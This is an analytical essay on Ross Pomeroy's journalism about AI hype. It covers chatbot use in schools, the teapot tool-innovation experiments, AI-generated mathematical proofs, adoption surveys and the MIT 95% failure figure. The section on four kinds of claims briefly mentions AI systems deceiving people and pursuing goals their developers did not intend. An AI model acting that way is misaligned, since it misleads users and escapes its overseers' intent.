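# Ross Pomeroy on AI hype and the limits of language models

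## Pomeroy's writing on AI and the kinds of claim it doubts

Steven Ross Pomeroy, who signs his work Ross Pomeroy, is a science writer and the editor of RealClearScience. RealClearScience (2025) describes itself as a portal to science news and opinion, and it shares articles from other outlets such as The Conversation. Pomeroy also writes for Big Think, an online magazine, where he has published articles about artificial intelligence (AI), including some on what the programs behind chatbots fail at, whether AI is a financial bubble, and whether AI systems deceive people. Much of this work is reports on studies or interviews with researchers, so a striking claim in one of the articles is often someone else's opinion.

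Pomeroy is a generalist, and AI is a small part of what he covers. One of his author pages at Big Think lists an article about companies adopting AI alongside one arguing for nuclear-powered spacecraft and another attacking speed reading. The same page includes articles on paranormal investigators, lifelong singles and the search for a physical signature of unconsciousness.

The AI articles listed on Pomeroy's Big Think author page vary in mood, and on their own they don't suggest that he opposes AI. He interviewed a co-founder of FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI systems for scientific research, who told him that "we can build AI scientists that are better than we are". He also talked to the former professional gamer Dennis Fong about using AI to make online gaming less toxic. Other pieces are more cautious. One is about "personhood" credentials, digital proofs that an account belongs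 to a human being. These might clear bots off the internet, but Pomeroy leaves open what the downsides would be. Another follows the contest between China and the world's chip companies.

### Language models, chatbots and agents

Most of the claims Pomeroy examines concern large language models. These are AI systems that developers first train to predict the next word across a vast amount of text and then, usually, to follow instructions and complete tasks. LIMSWiki's *Large language model* gives the standard account of the first stage of training.

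The model assigns a probability to every word that might come next in a passage. The training program then computes a penalty, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that did come next. If that probability was one half, the penalty is about 0.7; if it was one in a hundred, the penalty is about 4.6. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Both grammar and facts help the model predict the next word. For example, a model cannot reliably finish "The capital of Peru is" without having learned something about Peru.

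After this stage, a model mostly just continues text, and it may well answer a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further. Herbold, Hautli-Janisz and colleagues (2023) note in *A large-scale comparison of human-written versus ChatGPT-generated essays* that OpenAI fine-tuned the model behind the first ChatGPT on human-written content, partly to reduce bias and safety problems and partly to make its text more like a person's. Developers now also train models on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. "It only predicts the next word" is thus a fair description of how training begins, but it isn't enough to determine what the finished system can do.

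A chatbot is a program that answers people in conversation, today usually using a language model. An AI agent takes a series of actions towards a goal. The model proposes a step, such as running a command or opening a web page. Other software carries it out and returns the result to the model, which picks the next step. Claims about agents are harder to check than claims about a single answer. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) discussed one example, Google's announcement in May 2026 that a team of agents had built an entire operating system, reportedly from a single prompt. To judge such a claim, an outsider needs to know how well the product works, how much existing code the agents copied and how often a person stepped in.

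### Two articles on relying on chatbots

Two of Pomeroy's articles look at the people who use chatbots, and at first sight they pull in opposite directions.

He had published the earlier one by November 2023, when a college technology coordinator in Montreal shared it with readers. Scapin (2023), in *Students use calculators to do math. Let them use ChatGPT to write*, a post that reuses the article's title, summarizes the argument that schools let students use calculators once they have mastered the basics of mathematics and should treat writing and ChatGPT the same way. Pomeroy is therefore defending ChatGPT for students who can already write, which is a much narrower proposal than the title suggests.

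The article is based on a study by Herbold and colleagues, who draw the calculator comparison themselves. They took 90 essay topics from an online forum where students post their writing for feedback. For each topic they had one essay by a student, one from ChatGPT running GPT-3.5 and one from ChatGPT running GPT-4. In Germany, 111 secondary-school teachers rated the 270 essays on seven criteria from zero to six, without knowing who or what had written them. The student essays averaged 3.69, the GPT-3.5 essays 4.36 and the GPT-4 essays 4.68.

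The students were not native speakers of English, a limit that Pomeroy's article omits. This matters most for language mastery, where GPT-4 led the students by 1.35 points, its widest lead on any criterion. Native speakers would probably have narrowed that gap. But GPT-4 also led by a full point on logic and composition, where fluency should count for less, so the students' English doesn't seem to explain the whole result.

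A bigger gap between the study and the proposal is that the case for treating ChatGPT like a calculator depends on what happens to students who hand over their homework, which Herbold and colleagues did not measure. They measured essays and showed that a student in 2023 could get a better mark by giving the homework to ChatGPT, which is a good reason to change homework.

Leitzinger, a university teacher, thinks that students who have ChatGPT write for them miss the main thing, which is the thinking. "Writing is thinking, thinking is writing", Leitzinger told the news agency AFP in The Star's *'Writing is thinking'* (2025). On this view, the calculator is a bad comparison because a student using one still has to work out which sum to do, but can paste an essay question into ChatGPT without knowing anything about the subject. An anonymous student at a British university thought ChatGPT was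 fine for compiling lecture notes, searching and finding ideas, but not for writing the work itself.

Pomeroy's side can point to earlier opposition to classroom technology. Scientific American's *AI Can Transform the Classroom Just Like the Calculator* cites a mid-1970s survey in which 72% of respondents opposed giving calculators to seventh graders, who are about twelve. Pomeroy has made a similar point about phones, comparing the fervour against them in schools to past moral panics. This history is a reason to ask for evidence before banning anything, but it is not evidence about ChatGPT. A tool that drafts the whole argument may differ from all the earlier ones in exactly the way that worries Leitzinger.

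The later article takes up that worry, discussing how people hand over critical thinking to AI. It draws on research by Michael Gerlich of SBS Swiss Business School. It closes with a quotation, which Big Think also uses to introduce the article, about the choice each person must make between the convenience of letting AI think for them and doing the thinking themselves.

Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, asked whether people who use AI tools more think less critically, and whether "cognitive offloading" explains the link. Offloading means giving mental work to an outside aid, such as a notebook or chatbot. Gerlich recruited people in the UK through social media, collected 666 valid responses to a 23-question survey and interviewed 50 of the participants. Those who reported more AI use reported less critical thinking. Gerlich attributed −0.25 of the total association of −0.42 to offloading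 and the remaining −0.17 to a direct link.

These figures deserve less weight than their precision suggests. Gerlich measured critical thinking with a self-report questionnaire. It asks people questions such as how often they evaluate their sources and how confident they are of telling fake news from real news, so an overconfident person scores well. The Halpern assessment, an established test that Gerlich names as one basis for the questionnaire, has people work through 50 items instead. The questions on AI use are also loose. They give virtual assistants and recommendation algorithms as examples of AI tools but don't mention chatbots, so somebody who follows a streaming service's suggestions every evening could count as a heavy user. The sample was also unrepresentative, since 48.5% of respondents held doctorates, a far higher share than in the British public.

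Gerlich's numbers are also inconsistent. One table gives the correlation between AI use and critical thinking as −0.49, and the next gives it as −0.68. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, which is about 24% for the first figure and 46% for the second. Gerlich's regression, which predicts critical thinking from AI use and seven other terms, accounts for 24.4%. Adding terms to a regression of this kind cannot lower the share it explains, so if all three figures describe the same data, −0.68 is wrong. A second model explained 37% of the variation, but only about 12% when Gerlich tested it on respondents it had not been fitted to.

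Gerlich's *Correction* (2025) replaced a table that had duplicated the one next to it, and stated that the conclusions were unaffected. But the neighbouring table, which Gerlich cites for the effect of AI use on critical thinking, has rows for education, gender, occupation and age and none for AI use.

Even a flawless version of this survey could not show that AI use weakens thinking, because Gerlich questioned people only once. People who already dislike checking sources may be more likely to turn to AI. Age may also explain both AI use and scores, since the youngest respondents used AI most and scored lowest. Gerlich accepts that experiments would be needed to establish a cause.

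At least one such experiment exists, in mathematics. KQED reports that researchers randomly assigned classrooms to practise the same problems with ChatGPT, with an AI tutor running on ChatGPT, or with no technology, over four 90-minute sessions on four topics, and then tested the students. Those who had practised with ChatGPT learned less, but said in surveys that they did not think it had held them back. Those with the AI tutor believed they had done significantly better on the test, but they had not. Because the classrooms were assigned at random, weaker students choosing to use ChatGPT can't explain the results. The experiment does not show whether adults lose skills they already have. New Scientist reports evidence that trained professionals disengage their critical thinking when they use generative AI, but also that many researchers suspect the same tools could be made to improve people's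 thinking.

The two articles conflict less than they seem to. Pomeroy's 2023 rule is that students should learn to write first and use ChatGPT afterwards. The classroom experiment supports the first half of that rule, since it suggests that using ChatGPT while still learning a skill can get in the way of learning it. The second half assumes that a skill, once mastered, stays. Gerlich's hypothesis would undermine that assumption, because so many of the respondents had doctorates that mastery alone could hardly have protected them if the effect were real. But Gerlich's evidence is too weak to show that it is. For now, Pomeroy's rule looks reasonable for students who are past the basics, though it is uncertain what years of relying on a chatbot would do to them.

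### Hype and four separate claims

A claim about AI is hype if it is stronger than the evidence available when someone makes it. A boast from 2023 may therefore have been hype even if it had come true by 2026. Pessimistic claims can be hype too. It would be hype, for example, to claim from Gerlich's survey alone that AI is destroying people's ability to think.

People who call AI overhyped may be doubting different things. Often they doubt its abilities. The FutureHouse co-founder's talk of superhuman AI scientists and Google's claim about the operating system are both claims about what AI can do. Pomeroy's article on a study comparing children with language models is also about AI's abilities. Tests and finished work can settle such claims, at least in principle, but the answers go out of date quickly.

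Whether an AI system is conscious is a separate question from how capable it is. Consciousness means having subjective experience, and a program might solve hard problems without any. Scientific American's *Claude 4 Chatbot Raises Questions about AI Consciousness* discusses a chatbot that talks as though it might be conscious. Such talk is poor evidence either way, because a model trained on many people's descriptions of their inner lives can produce similar sentences whether or not it experiences anything. Pomeroy interviewed the neuroscientist Erik Hoel about the science of consciousness.

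In his article on the supposed AI bubble, Pomeroy also considers what AI is worth economically. The evidence for this is revenue, costs and how many people and firms use the technology. Investors who pay too much for an excellent product can still be ruined.

Pomeroy takes up the last claim, about danger, in his article on deceptive AI. A system can cause harm by making mistakes, when people misuse it, or by pursuing a goal in ways its developers did not intend. None of these requires the system to be conscious, and even a system that performs its task poorly can cause harm through its mistakes.

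The four kinds of claim are related in some ways. A system that could do nothing would be worth nothing, and greater ability usually means that more can go wrong. But a writer can doubt one kind without doubting the others. For example, a program might find security holes in banking software. Someone may doubt that it feels anything, that it could do a programmer's whole job or that its developer will ever recoup its cost, and still have good reason to worry about the bank's security.

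## Whether language models can innovate or only imitate

Pomeroy's article "Young children trounce large language models in a simple problem-solving task" is about an experiment by psychologists at the University of California, Berkeley. He concludes from it that, "for now, at least", language models imitate what people have already written and do not innovate.

In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) use "imitation" to mean reproducing associations and knowledge that a culture already has. In their experiment, "innovation" means finding a new use for an object based on what it can do rather than what people usually pair it with.

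### Drawing a circle with a teapot

Yiu and colleagues tested 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and five language models. In one problem, someone has to draw a circle without a compass and can choose a ruler, a teapot with a round bottom or a stove. The teapot works because tracing its base makes a circle, even though teapots have nothing to do with geometry. The ruler is tempting because people associate it with compasses, but its straight edge doesn't help, and the stove is irrelevant.

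For the imitation task, Yiu and colleagues showed the same objects and asked which would "go best" with the compass. The correct answer here is the ruler, so an association that gives the correct answer to one question gives the wrong answer to the other. Because the order of the options sometimes changed a model's answer, the researchers asked each model every question in all six possible orders and averaged the results.

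| Group or model | Imitation: which object goes with the usual tool | Innovation: which object can replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

Random guessing among three objects would score 33%. The oldest of the OpenAI models, text-davinci-003, scored far lower on the innovation task, which would be consistent with a bias toward the tempting object over the useful one.

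### From the scores to the conclusion

Pomeroy concludes that language models do not innovate. The argument for this is that they learn statistical associations between words, while choosing the teapot takes causal knowledge that tracing around an object leaves its outline, and the models chose worse than the children did.

Models do start out by learning associations between words, but the facts they pick up in learning to predict text include causal ones. Somebody has very probably explained online how to draw a circle around a cup, so a model need not answer "ruler" when asked what to draw a circle with.

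The same point makes it less certain how much causal reasoning the task needs. A model trained on instructions for tracing a cup needs only a small inference to choose the teapot, and so does a child who has traced a cup at nursery. Nobody had to think of the teapot either, because it was one of three options. The task tests whether someone can resist a tempting association, which is a mild form of innovation.

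Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025) made the task harder in *Reasoning about Affordances*. They wrote 20 new problems, which could not have been in the models' training data, and included two tempting objects in each instead of one. One problem was to carry water without a glass, and the right choice was a swimming cap. GPT-3.5 chose it 10% of the time, and one of its answers included the objection that the cap is designed to keep water out. GPT-4o, a later model, chose it every time, with the explanation that a waterproof cap held upside down would also keep water in. GPT-4o's response looks much more like reasoning from what an object can do than like word association.

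The prompt also made a large difference. When Gjerde and colleagues told GPT-4o to name only the object it chose, it scored about 12 points below a group of 100 British adults. When they told it to assess each object before choosing, it scored 85%, less than a point below the adults. Yiu and colleagues had not tried this kind of prompt, so their scores may understate what even the 2023 models could do.

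GPT-4o did worse than people in a second experiment with nine objects to choose from. It scored 71% and people scored 79%, although this time the researchers did not prompt it to assess each object. It also did very badly at choosing a substitute for a kitchen knife to cut a cucumber into cubes. The answer was a ruler, which 80% of people chose, but GPT-4o tended to pick a vegetable peeler because a ruler isn't sharp. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that it may be hard to learn what a thin, hard edge does to a cucumber without ever handling one.

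The models did worse than the children in 2023, but "trounce" fits only some of them. On the innovation task, GPT-3.5 Turbo was 26 points behind the children and text-davinci-003 was 76 behind. GPT-4 was 9.3 points behind, a smaller gap than the 10.5 points between the children and the adults. Gjerde and colleagues point out that nobody concluded from the gap between children and adults that children struggle with tool innovation.

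The gap between GPT-4 and the children might be due to chance. Each average has a standard error, a measure of how far it could be off because of the particular sample. The standard error is 3.2 points for the children and 4.3 for GPT-4, which gives the gap a standard error of about 5.3 points. The gap is roughly 1.75 times that, and researchers usually want about twice before they rule out chance. This calculation is rough because the children's scores vary from child to child, while GPT-4's vary from problem to problem. The gap between GPT-4 and the adults, at nearly 20 points, is far too large to attribute to chance.

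The psychologists Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik softened their wording as the models improved. Their draft *Imitation versus Innovation* (May 2023), written before they had tested GPT-4, called models "much less capable than both adults and children" at choosing a new tool. By October they had added GPT-4 and wrote "less capable than humans". When they discuss GPT-4 by itself, they say only that it is not as innovative as adults.

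The format of the task also differed, since the children watched animations of each scene and the models read text. The Association for Psychological Science's press release, *Artificial Intelligence Systems Excel at Imitation, but Not Innovation*, describes the children as reading or hearing text descriptions, but Yiu and colleagues report using animations in the test behind the published scores. They mention ongoing work in which children also succeeded with text alone, but give no figures for it. The difference in format may not matter much. In the second experiment by Gjerde and colleagues, adults scored 88% when the objects appeared as words and 85% when they appeared as pictures, though a four-year-old could get more out of an animation than an adult does.

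Even if the children's lead is real, it does not show that language models cannot innovate. If choosing the teapot counts as innovation, GPT-4 innovated about three times out of four; otherwise, the experiment did not measure innovation. The scores do support the claim that most language models of 2023 were much worse than young children at putting familiar objects to unfamiliar uses, and that the best one was probably somewhat worse.

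### Libraries and aeroplanes

Yiu and colleagues also defend a broader view that predates their results. They call a language model a "cultural technology", like writing, print or a library, that helps people get at what other people already know, and they think it is a mistake to regard it as an agent with some amount of intelligence. In their view, a culture needs imitation to spread its discoveries and innovation to make them, and innovation depends on contact with a changing world. A program trained only to predict text lacks the contact that a three-year-old gets by exploring objects.

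The experiment fits this view but does not establish it, since a language model chose the teapot three times out of four, which a library would not do. The psychologists also say they did not intend a decisive contest between people and machines, though Pomeroy's headline more or less presents their work as one.

Pomeroy illustrates the idea with a thought experiment in which a model that knew only birds could never devise an aeroplane. The argument relies on intuition, and a person who knew only birds could not have devised one either. The people who did also knew about kites, gliders and petrol engines, and they crashed many prototypes in testing. A fairer version would give a model everything people knew just before a discovery and see whether it could make the discovery itself. AI companies have now done something close to that in mathematics.

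### New theorems

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a two-by-two grid with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger grids, both are still sums of products of entries, but half of the products have a minus sign in the determinant.

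A 20-by-20 grid has about 2.4 billion billion such products, but the determinant's minus signs allow a shortcut that takes only a few thousand operations. Valiant conjectured that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains Anthropic's proof that calculating the permanent of an n-by-n grid by addition and multiplication takes at least about 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) steps, for some constant c. Any polynomial, such as n^5 or n^50, can be written as 2^(k log n). Since (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows k log n for any fixed k, no polynomial number of steps is enough.

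Nobody had written this proof before, so a model could not have produced it by reproducing knowledge the culture already had. Even if the models only rearranged known methods, human mathematicians reuse old tricks too, and nobody takes that as a sign that they can't innovate. The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that both proofs end with diagonalization, which he calls "the oldest trick in the book", but he describes the steps leading up to it as highly nontrivial. Neither proof uses geometric complexity theory, the research programme that mathematicians had built for this problem.

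Another result bears directly on Yiu's claim in the Association for Psychological Science press release that models can summarize conventional wisdom but cannot "abandon" it or "improve on" it as a young person can. For decades, the conventional wisdom was that the best possible method for multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers would need about n^2 operations. Aaronson recalls in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that colleagues were extremely confident of this exponent. On 24 November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the true exponent is 9/4, not the 2 that a model would have given if it could only repeat the prevailing opinion. With the best possible method, doubling the size of very large grids therefore multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 4 under the expected exponent and 8 with the method taught in schools.

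Aaronson also quotes three computer scientists, Khanna, Putterman and Song, who published a faster method for a classic problem about networks. They say that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" and that they themselves checked and simplified the work. In October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had spent years trying to prove it. In a message that Aaronson (2026) reproduces in *Shtetl-Optimized*, she complains that the paper is horribly written and adds that it "invents a completely new bizarre code".

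Given these results, the general claim that language models cannot innovate is false, but the theory behind it is more defensible. Yiu and colleagues were writing about systems trained mainly to predict text, and they allowed that AI systems that learn by acting and observing the results might come closer to discovering truths. Training on problems with checkable answers, where a plausible mistake is not rewarded, provides some of the feedback from reality that a text predictor lacks.

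### Finding out how a machine works

But a proof needs no contact with the physical world, and the Berkeley psychologists care most about causal discovery. In 2023 they described experiments with a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up when certain blocks are on it. Children as young as four worked out the rule by playing with the machine. The language models of the time did not work it out when given the children's observations in words. Some models produced answers that cited the psychologists' own earlier articles as their source.

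*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version of the experiment, which Yiu and Gopnik both worked on. It has four objects, some of which are "nexioms". Under one rule, any nexiom switches the machine on, and under the other, all the nexioms have to be on it together. With 16 possible sets of nexioms and two rules, there are 32 possible explanations. The "any" rule is easy to work out, because each nexiom switches the machine on by itself. The "all" rule is harder, because if the machine lights up with A and B on it, then A, B or the pair could be responsible, and finding out which takes more tests. This time the models chose their own tests, as the adults did.

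GPT-5, a 2025 model, found both the rule and the nexioms in all 24 of its trials with the "any" rule and in 22 of 24 with the "all" rule. Among the adults, 48 of 51 found both with the "any" rule and 34 of 51 with the "all" rule. Other models did much worse, and one solved only 1 of 24 trials with the "all" rule.

Samiei and colleagues stress that even strong models generally fell short of the top people on the "all" rule. On accuracy this was bound to happen, because they defined the top people as participants who got everything right. The number of tests each group needed is more informative. In successful trials with the "all" rule, the six top people averaged 8.5 tests, fewer than GPT-5's 10.4, while successful adults as a whole averaged 11.2. Because the study included no children, it can't show how GPT-5 would compare with the four-year-olds.

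Newer models seem to explore better still. OpenAI's launch page for *GPT-6 Astra*, a model released in September 2026, reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests exploring and solving unfamiliar environments. On the same page, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation says the model used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. These environments are still simulated, so the cucumber problem may remain.

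### Where models still look imitative

Some recent evidence favours Pomeroy's side. University of Amsterdam (2025) reports a comparison of children and language models on analogies, in which the models appeared unable to apply the underlying structure once the context changed. Yiu and colleagues found the same kind of failure, though the best models of late 2026 may no longer have this problem.

The most relevant evidence comes from the research group Epoch AI. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes giving models tasks that the staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marking the results by the same standards as people's work. The leading models averaged 65% in October, and the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, reached about 82% in November. However, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports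 that none of six models met the standard for an employee on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

The proof of VP ≠ VNP came the same month, but it was a different kind of work from planning a research project. Valiant had already posed the question, and software could check every line of the answer. Someone planning a research project has to decide which question is worth asking, and no program can check whether they chose well.

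## Whether AI is a bubble

A financial bubble forms when investors pay far more for something than its future earnings can justify. In 2025, many people suspected that AI was a bubble. In a Big Think article that year, "AI adoption rates look weak — but the data hides a bigger story", Pomeroy split the issue into three questions.

Pomeroy sees "a strong case" that some AI start-ups and their suppliers are overvalued, judging by their current finances. He thinks the hype has "probably" run ahead of the technology, both about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and about the rapid destruction of jobs. But he says AI "undeniably" will not fizzle out or be remembered as a Silicon Valley delusion. Most of the article concerns this last claim, and his main evidence is how many people and firms use AI and whether they get anything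 out of it.

### How many firms and people use AI

Pomeroy cites a June 2025 report from QuantumBlack, McKinsey's AI arm, which found that about eight in ten companies used generative AI but that it had little effect on profits. He also cites US Census Bureau figures showing that companies of all sizes cut their use of AI starting in June. The share of large companies using AI fell from about 14% to about 12%, according to MTLC's *The AI Bubble Isn’t Bursting. It’s Growing Up*.

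One survey found 80% and another 12% because they asked different questions. Until October 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) explains that a firm that used AI only for marketing or accounting could truthfully answer no. In the European Union, where a similar survey covers every purpose, about five times as many firms use AI for any purpose as use it in production. When the Bureau began asking about "any of its business functions" in November 2025, the American rate rose from about 10% to 17%. Two surveys of small businesses, which appear in Brookings' *How are Americans using AI*, asked looser questions and produced much higher figures.

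| What the survey measured | Who answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI used to produce goods or services in the last two weeks | US firms, late 2025 (Census Bureau) | about 10% |
| AI used in any business function in the last two weeks | US firms, from November 2025 (Census Bureau) | 17% |
| Generative AI used by the business | US small businesses, 2025 (Chamber of Commerce) | 58% |
| Generative AI used by the company | Companies, 2025 (QuantumBlack) | about 80% |
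| AI tools used by at least one employee | Small business owners (Initiative for a Competitive Inner City) | 89% |

The narrow wording explains why the Census figure was low, but not why it fell, since the Bureau asked the same question before and after June. The fall doesn't seem to have lasted. Across firms of all sizes, the rate rose from about 7% in early 2025 to about 10% by the end of the year. Pomeroy had reported that both QuantumBlack and the researchers behind another gloomy study would call the decline temporary, and they would have been right. Other commentators saw the figures as a sign of stagnation. Conversable Economist's *How Much Are US Firms Using AI Tools* (2025) quotes a headline in The Economist that November: "Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening".

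Pomeroy's figures on how many individuals use AI come from a survey by three economists. By late 2024, nearly 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI. Of those with jobs, 23% had used it for work in the previous week and 9% used it every working day. Counting from each technology's first mass-market product, generative AI spread as fast at work as the personal computer did, and its overall use grew faster than that of either the computer or the internet.

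Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* supports the comparison. A tenth of Americans were using ChatGPT every week within two years of its launch, while the trend for earlier household technologies suggested it would take about eight years. Electricity took some four decades to reach 70% of homes. But home computers used to be expensive, and only about 5% of ChatGPT's users paid for it in April 2025. Pomeroy mentions this difference in cost. Because of it, the speed of adoption is much better evidence of how many people wanted to try AI than of how much it was worth to them.

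### The 95% figure

The other gloomy study was *The GenAI Divide*, from a project called NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) reviewed 300 publicly disclosed AI initiatives, interviewed representatives of 52 organizations and surveyed 153 senior leaders. They reported that "95% of organizations are getting zero return" on generative AI. Fortune's Estrada (2025), in *MIT report*, turned this into a headline about 95% of company pilots failing, and the claim spread widely. Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, describes how it helped drive down technology shares that week.

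The 95% figure comes from a chart of how far organizations got with AI tools built for a specific task. Out of every 100 firms, 60 looked into such a tool, 20 ran a pilot and 5 put one into successful use. The other 95 firms make up the 95%, but 80 of them never ran a pilot, so they had nothing that could fail. Of the 20 that did run one, 5 succeeded, which is 25%.

The podcaster Rob Wiblin (2026) set out this objection in detail, comparing the headline to saying that 95% of Tinder users have failing marriages when most have never been on a date. The same chart also gives figures for general tools such as ChatGPT. Out of 100 firms, 50 piloted one and 40 put it into successful use, so 80% of the pilots succeeded.

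Challapally and colleagues discount those 40 firms because general tools mostly help individual workers, with no visible effect on profits. That is a fair point, since a firm doesn't automatically earn more when its staff write emails faster. Wiblin replies that a competently managed firm should be able to profit from more productive staff. That may be true, but the study did not measure whether firms had done so. Either way, "zero return" is too strong for firms whose workers were getting more done.

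The corrected figure of 25% is also uncertain. Wiblin thinks the 5% probably comes from the 52 interviews, which would mean two or three companies succeeded. If three of the 52 succeeded, the usual margin of error puts the true share anywhere from about 1% to 16%. If about ten ran a pilot and three of those succeeded, the success rate among firms that tried could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The 25% is also a share of firms rather than pilots, and one firm may have run several pilots.

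Wiblin calls the standard for success extremely high because a tool had to have a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. The wording is demanding, but a remark by a user or an executive could be enough evidence that a tool had met the standard.

Pomeroy handled the study better than most journalists. He gave the correct sample sizes, while Kahn wrote of 150 executives and 350 employees. He quoted the claim about organizations, not the headline about pilots, and he argued that weak returns so far did not mean AI was useless. But he questioned only how the 95% figure was interpreted, not which group it was a percentage of. A reader of his article could still believe that 95% of firms had tried AI and got nothing from it. Pointing out that most firms had never piloted a custom tool would have helped his case more than almost anything he included.

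He made more of a different finding, the "shadow AI economy". Only 40% of companies had bought an official subscription to a language model, yet workers at more than 90% of them regularly used personal AI tools for their jobs. This suggests that official projects are a poor guide to how much AI is used at work. The 90% figure is easy to misread, because it includes companies where only some workers use AI, but a chart in the study labels it as the share of *employees* who use it regularly. Elsewhere Challapally and colleagues put personal use among knowledge workers at just over 40%, which is much closer to what the economists found.

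### What the sources had to sell

Pomeroy's main interviewee, Alexander Sukharevsky, leads QuantumBlack, which sells ready-made AI agents and software for building them. Sukharevsky told Pomeroy that companies were more willing to transform themselves than at any time in his career, and described agents as "an infinite army of interns". Pomeroy mentions QuantumBlack's products only near the end and doesn't suggest that readers should discount the forecasts.

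Pomeroy does not mention the interests behind the MIT study. NANDA builds infrastructure that lets agents from different companies work together. Challapally and colleagues conclude that business tools fail because they don't remember or learn. They recommend agents as the remedy and list NANDA among the frameworks that will determine which vendors succeed. Kahn pointed out this incentive in August 2025, before Pomeroy's article came out, but added that there was no sign of skewed results. Wiblin notes that all four people behind the study were developing or selling agent technology.

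The researchers' interest in the answer may have affected how they read their own survey, though it doesn't make their answer wrong. Respondents ranked unwillingness to adopt new tools as the most common obstacle, followed by the quality of the models' output. Challapally and colleagues nevertheless list model quality among the "myths" about what holds AI back, and name the failure to learn as the core barrier.

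The agreement between the NANDA researchers and QuantumBlack, which reassures Pomeroy, is weak evidence because both stood to gain from the story that today's tools disappoint and agents will fix the problem. The economists' survey was not tied to any such product, and it is the best evidence in the article.

The contrast between chatbots and agents matters to Pomeroy's argument because he expects agents to bring the returns that chatbots have not. He describes chatbots as designed to answer questions "from a predefined knowledge base". That fits an old-fashioned customer-service bot with prepared answers, but ChatGPT composes new text and can work on a document it has never seen before. Pomeroy's own examples of what chatbots do include summarizing meetings, and the content of a new meeting would not be in a predefined knowledge base.

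A corporate lawyer interviewed for the MIT study said her firm had paid $50,000 for a specialized contract-analysis tool, but she kept going back to ChatGPT for drafting because she could steer it until she got what she wanted. She liked its range but complained that it forgot her clients' preferences and repeated mistakes she had already corrected. Pomeroy is right that an agent can do things a chatbot can't, but he underrates the chatbot.

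### Whether AI has fizzled out

By late 2026, the prediction that AI would not fizzle out looks very safe. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which collects adoption surveys, reports that 62% of Americans used generative AI at work or at home in May 2026. Nearly nine in ten of these users used it every week, but only a quarter, or about 15% of Americans, used it every day. Two surveys show use at work rising towards 50%, while a third shows it falling.

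Customer spending is better evidence. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, took in $17 billion between July and September 2026, up from $1.4 billion in the same months of 2025. Most of this came from metered use, in which customers pay for the amount of text and other data the models process, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Customers can stop using a metered service if they get nothing out of it.

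"Undeniably" was still a strong word for a forecast. In most of the countries the Stanford lab covers, executives questioned in mid-2026 expected their firms to use less generative AI over the next three years, with American, British and German firms expecting the largest falls. But they expected to use more of other kinds of AI, such as robotics. These answers give reason to doubt that adoption will keep rising everywhere, but they do not suggest that AI will disappear.

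### AGI and jobs

Pomeroy's view that the hype about AGI had "probably" outrun the technology has held up less well. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gives them tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task by how long a skilled person needs for it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls that in January 2026 the best model had a time horizon of about five hours, and that Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March, a newer model had reached about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours.

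In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were still improving quickly and had become harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that METR had added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and that some abilities were still growing exponentially. But the models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

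Succeeding half the time is also less useful than it may sound, because a company that gives an agent a job that would take a person a day and a half has to pay somebody to find out which attempts worked. These models are therefore not AGI in the sense of doing most intellectual work as well as people. But their progress, together with AI's new mathematical proofs, suggests that AI is advancing faster than Pomeroy thinks. He ends the article by noting that the Industrial Revolution took eight decades, and that even a transformation four times as fast, which would take twenty years, would leave "a long ride to go". He gives no reason for choosing four.

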